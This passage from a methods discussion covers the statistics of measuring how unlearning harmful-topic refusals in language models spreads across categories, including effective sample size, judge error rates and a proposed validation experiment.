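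A developer may care about differences between categories, for example whether removing refusals about fraud will also affect refusals about weapons. The unit of analysis is then the category, and the example has only two. The p-value of 0.002 treats the six prompts as if they were independent. With two categories, chance alone would put the larger loss in the nearer one half the time.

Testing more prompts helps less than one might expect. If $n$ prompts fall into categories of $m$ prompts each, and the correlation between losses within a category is $\rho$, they carry roughly as much information about the average as

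$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With 200 prompts in two categories of 100 and $\rho=0.3$, that is $200/30.7\approx6.5$.

All the prompts tested on one edited model share that model's training data, settings and random seed. Testing a thousand prompts can show precisely what happened in that edit, but not whether the next edit would follow the same pattern. Mushtaq and colleagues, for instance, tested seven domains but made only two main removals per model. If distance were useless and each edit were equally likely to show a positive or a negative relationship, two edits would both show the predicted relationship a quarter of the time. With 20 edits, at least 15 would show it only 2% of the time.

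Kadadekar applied the same principle to uncertainty estimates. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by resampling the existing data. Kadadekar resampled whole prompts with all their responses, since responses to one prompt resemble each other. A formula based on the average vectors also correctly predicted whether the score would be above or below chance in ten of 12 combinations of dataset and text model. That would be significant ($p=0.019$) if the combinations were independent, but they shared datasets and text models, so Kadadekar treats the result as descriptive.

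Noise can also hide a real relationship. If $R_d$ is the share of the variation in distance that would reappear in a repeat measurement, and $R_b$ is the same for behaviour, then random errors reduce the true correlation to

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_d R_b}.$$

When noise accounts for half the variance in each of the two measurements being compared, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence against a distance measure unless the study also reports how repeatable its measurements are.

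A statistically significant relationship may still be of little use. Kadadekar used separate data to choose a threshold at which the better score, based on the difference between the averages, would accept at most 5% of unsafe responses. On the test data, it accepted only 15% to 26% of the safe responses in one collection and 7% to 10% in the other. For a study of spread, the equivalent test is to fix a distance beyond which prompts count as unaffected, then report how many affected prompts lie beyond it.

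### Errors in the behavioural scores

Errors in scoring the behaviour can make even a perfect distance measure look poor, or make a useless one look good if the errors correlate with distance. Balaji and colleagues checked their automated scores against three human annotators, who all labelled the same 175 answers. The annotators agreed well about which answers were safe, with a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

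LlamaGuard, the automated judge, missed 49% of unsafe answers overall but 74% of those given after unlearning. If a judge misses more unsafe answers after unlearning than before, unlearning can appear to work when it hasn't. Suppose 30% of answers are unsafe both before and after unlearning, but the judge misses 40% of them before and 74% after. The reported rate of unsafe answers then falls from 18% to 8%.

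If $t$ is the true share of unsafe answers, $s$ the share of those the judge catches and $f$ the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, then the reported share is

$$q=s\,t+f\,(1-t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

After unlearning, $s$ is 0.26. If we ignore false alarms, a reported 4% means that $0.04/0.26\approx15\%$ of answers are unsafe. But LlamaGuard also flagged about 2.9% of safe answers overall. If that rate held after unlearning, most of the reported 4% would be false alarms, and only about 5% of answers would be unsafe. The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which Balaji and colleagues don't report separately for unlearned models.

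The 74% miss rate is uncertain too, because it appears to rest on fewer than 20 unsafe answers. If the judge missed 14 of 19, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 51% to 88%. Even with no false alarms, a reported unsafe rate of 4% could then correspond to a true rate anywhere from 8% to 33%.

Searching for refusal phrases produces the opposite error. This method counted about 16% of safe answers as successful attacks, including answers that repeated the question or said "I don't know" over and over. Such answers are common after unlearning. If they are most common on prompts close to the forget set, the method will underestimate the effect of unlearning where it is strongest.

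Automated judges can also err by flagging too many answers, rather than by calling too many safe. In Frank's study, the Gemini judge labelled 43 of 96 answers as politically evasive, but a human reviewer agreed with only 14 of those labels. An error rate measured for one judge on one kind of answer shouldn't be used to correct results from a different judge or for a different kind of answer.

A measure can score the wrong quantity. Refusal rate, for example, clearly missed a change in how Qwen models avoided politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 questions and the later Qwen3.5-4B refused none, which alone would suggest less censorship. But the later model's answers received the maximum score of 5 for following the official line, compared with 4.83 for the earlier model's. The Gemini judge gave these scores, so they may be somewhat inflated.

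### A validation experiment

A good test of whether distance predicts spread would need many separate edits. Researchers could choose 20 narrow categories of harmful request, such as telephone fraud and forged documents, and unlearn each one separately in three model families using two methods, which would produce 120 edited models. Each model would answer 50 harmful prompts from every category and a harmless counterpart to each, or 2,000 prompts in all. This would give 240,000 answers, fewer than the number of questions in RippleBench.

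Making that many edits is feasible. Kwon and colleagues compute their edits directly from a model's weights and hidden states, without further training. Each edit took about two minutes on a language model with a billion parameters, compared with tens of minutes for the usual methods. They tested the method on facts about fictitious authors, and it may not work as well on harmful answers.

Eight of the 20 categories would be for development. Researchers could compare as many layers, tokens and distances as they liked, using only removals and test prompts from those eight. They would then fix a single formula that predicts how much behaviour on one category will change after another is removed. The formula could include the refusal rate before the edit as well as the distance.

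Before making any edits in the other 12 categories, the researchers would publish a forecast based on hidden-state distances for every pair of them, along with three simpler forecasts for comparison. The first would use text similarity from a separate embedding model, the second would use only the refusal rate before the edit, and the third would predict the average change from the development set for every pair. Hidden-state distances are worth computing only if their forecasts are more accurate than all three.

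For a few categories, the researchers would repeat the edit with five random seeds and train a copy of the model on the retain set alone. The spread between seeds limits how accurate any forecast can be. If two runs of the same edit differ by 10 points, a formula can't be expected to predict the result much more closely than that.

Human annotators would check about 20 answers from each edited model, without knowing which model an answer came from or how far the prompt was from the target. The sample of 2,400 should include answers that the automated judge called safe, because most of its mistakes after unlearning are among them. Annotators should also label answers from the unedited models, so the researchers can estimate the judge's error rates separately before and after unlearning, and for near and far prompts.

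The analysis would treat the 12 held-out categories as the sample. For each one, the researchers would average the forecast errors over models, methods and test categories, then compare the hidden-state forecast with the text-similarity forecast. If the two were equally good, the hidden-state forecast would have the lower error in at least 10 of the 12 categories only about 2% of the time. If the hidden-state forecast isn't clearly better, developers could use text similarity instead, which takes less compute and doesn't require access to hidden states.
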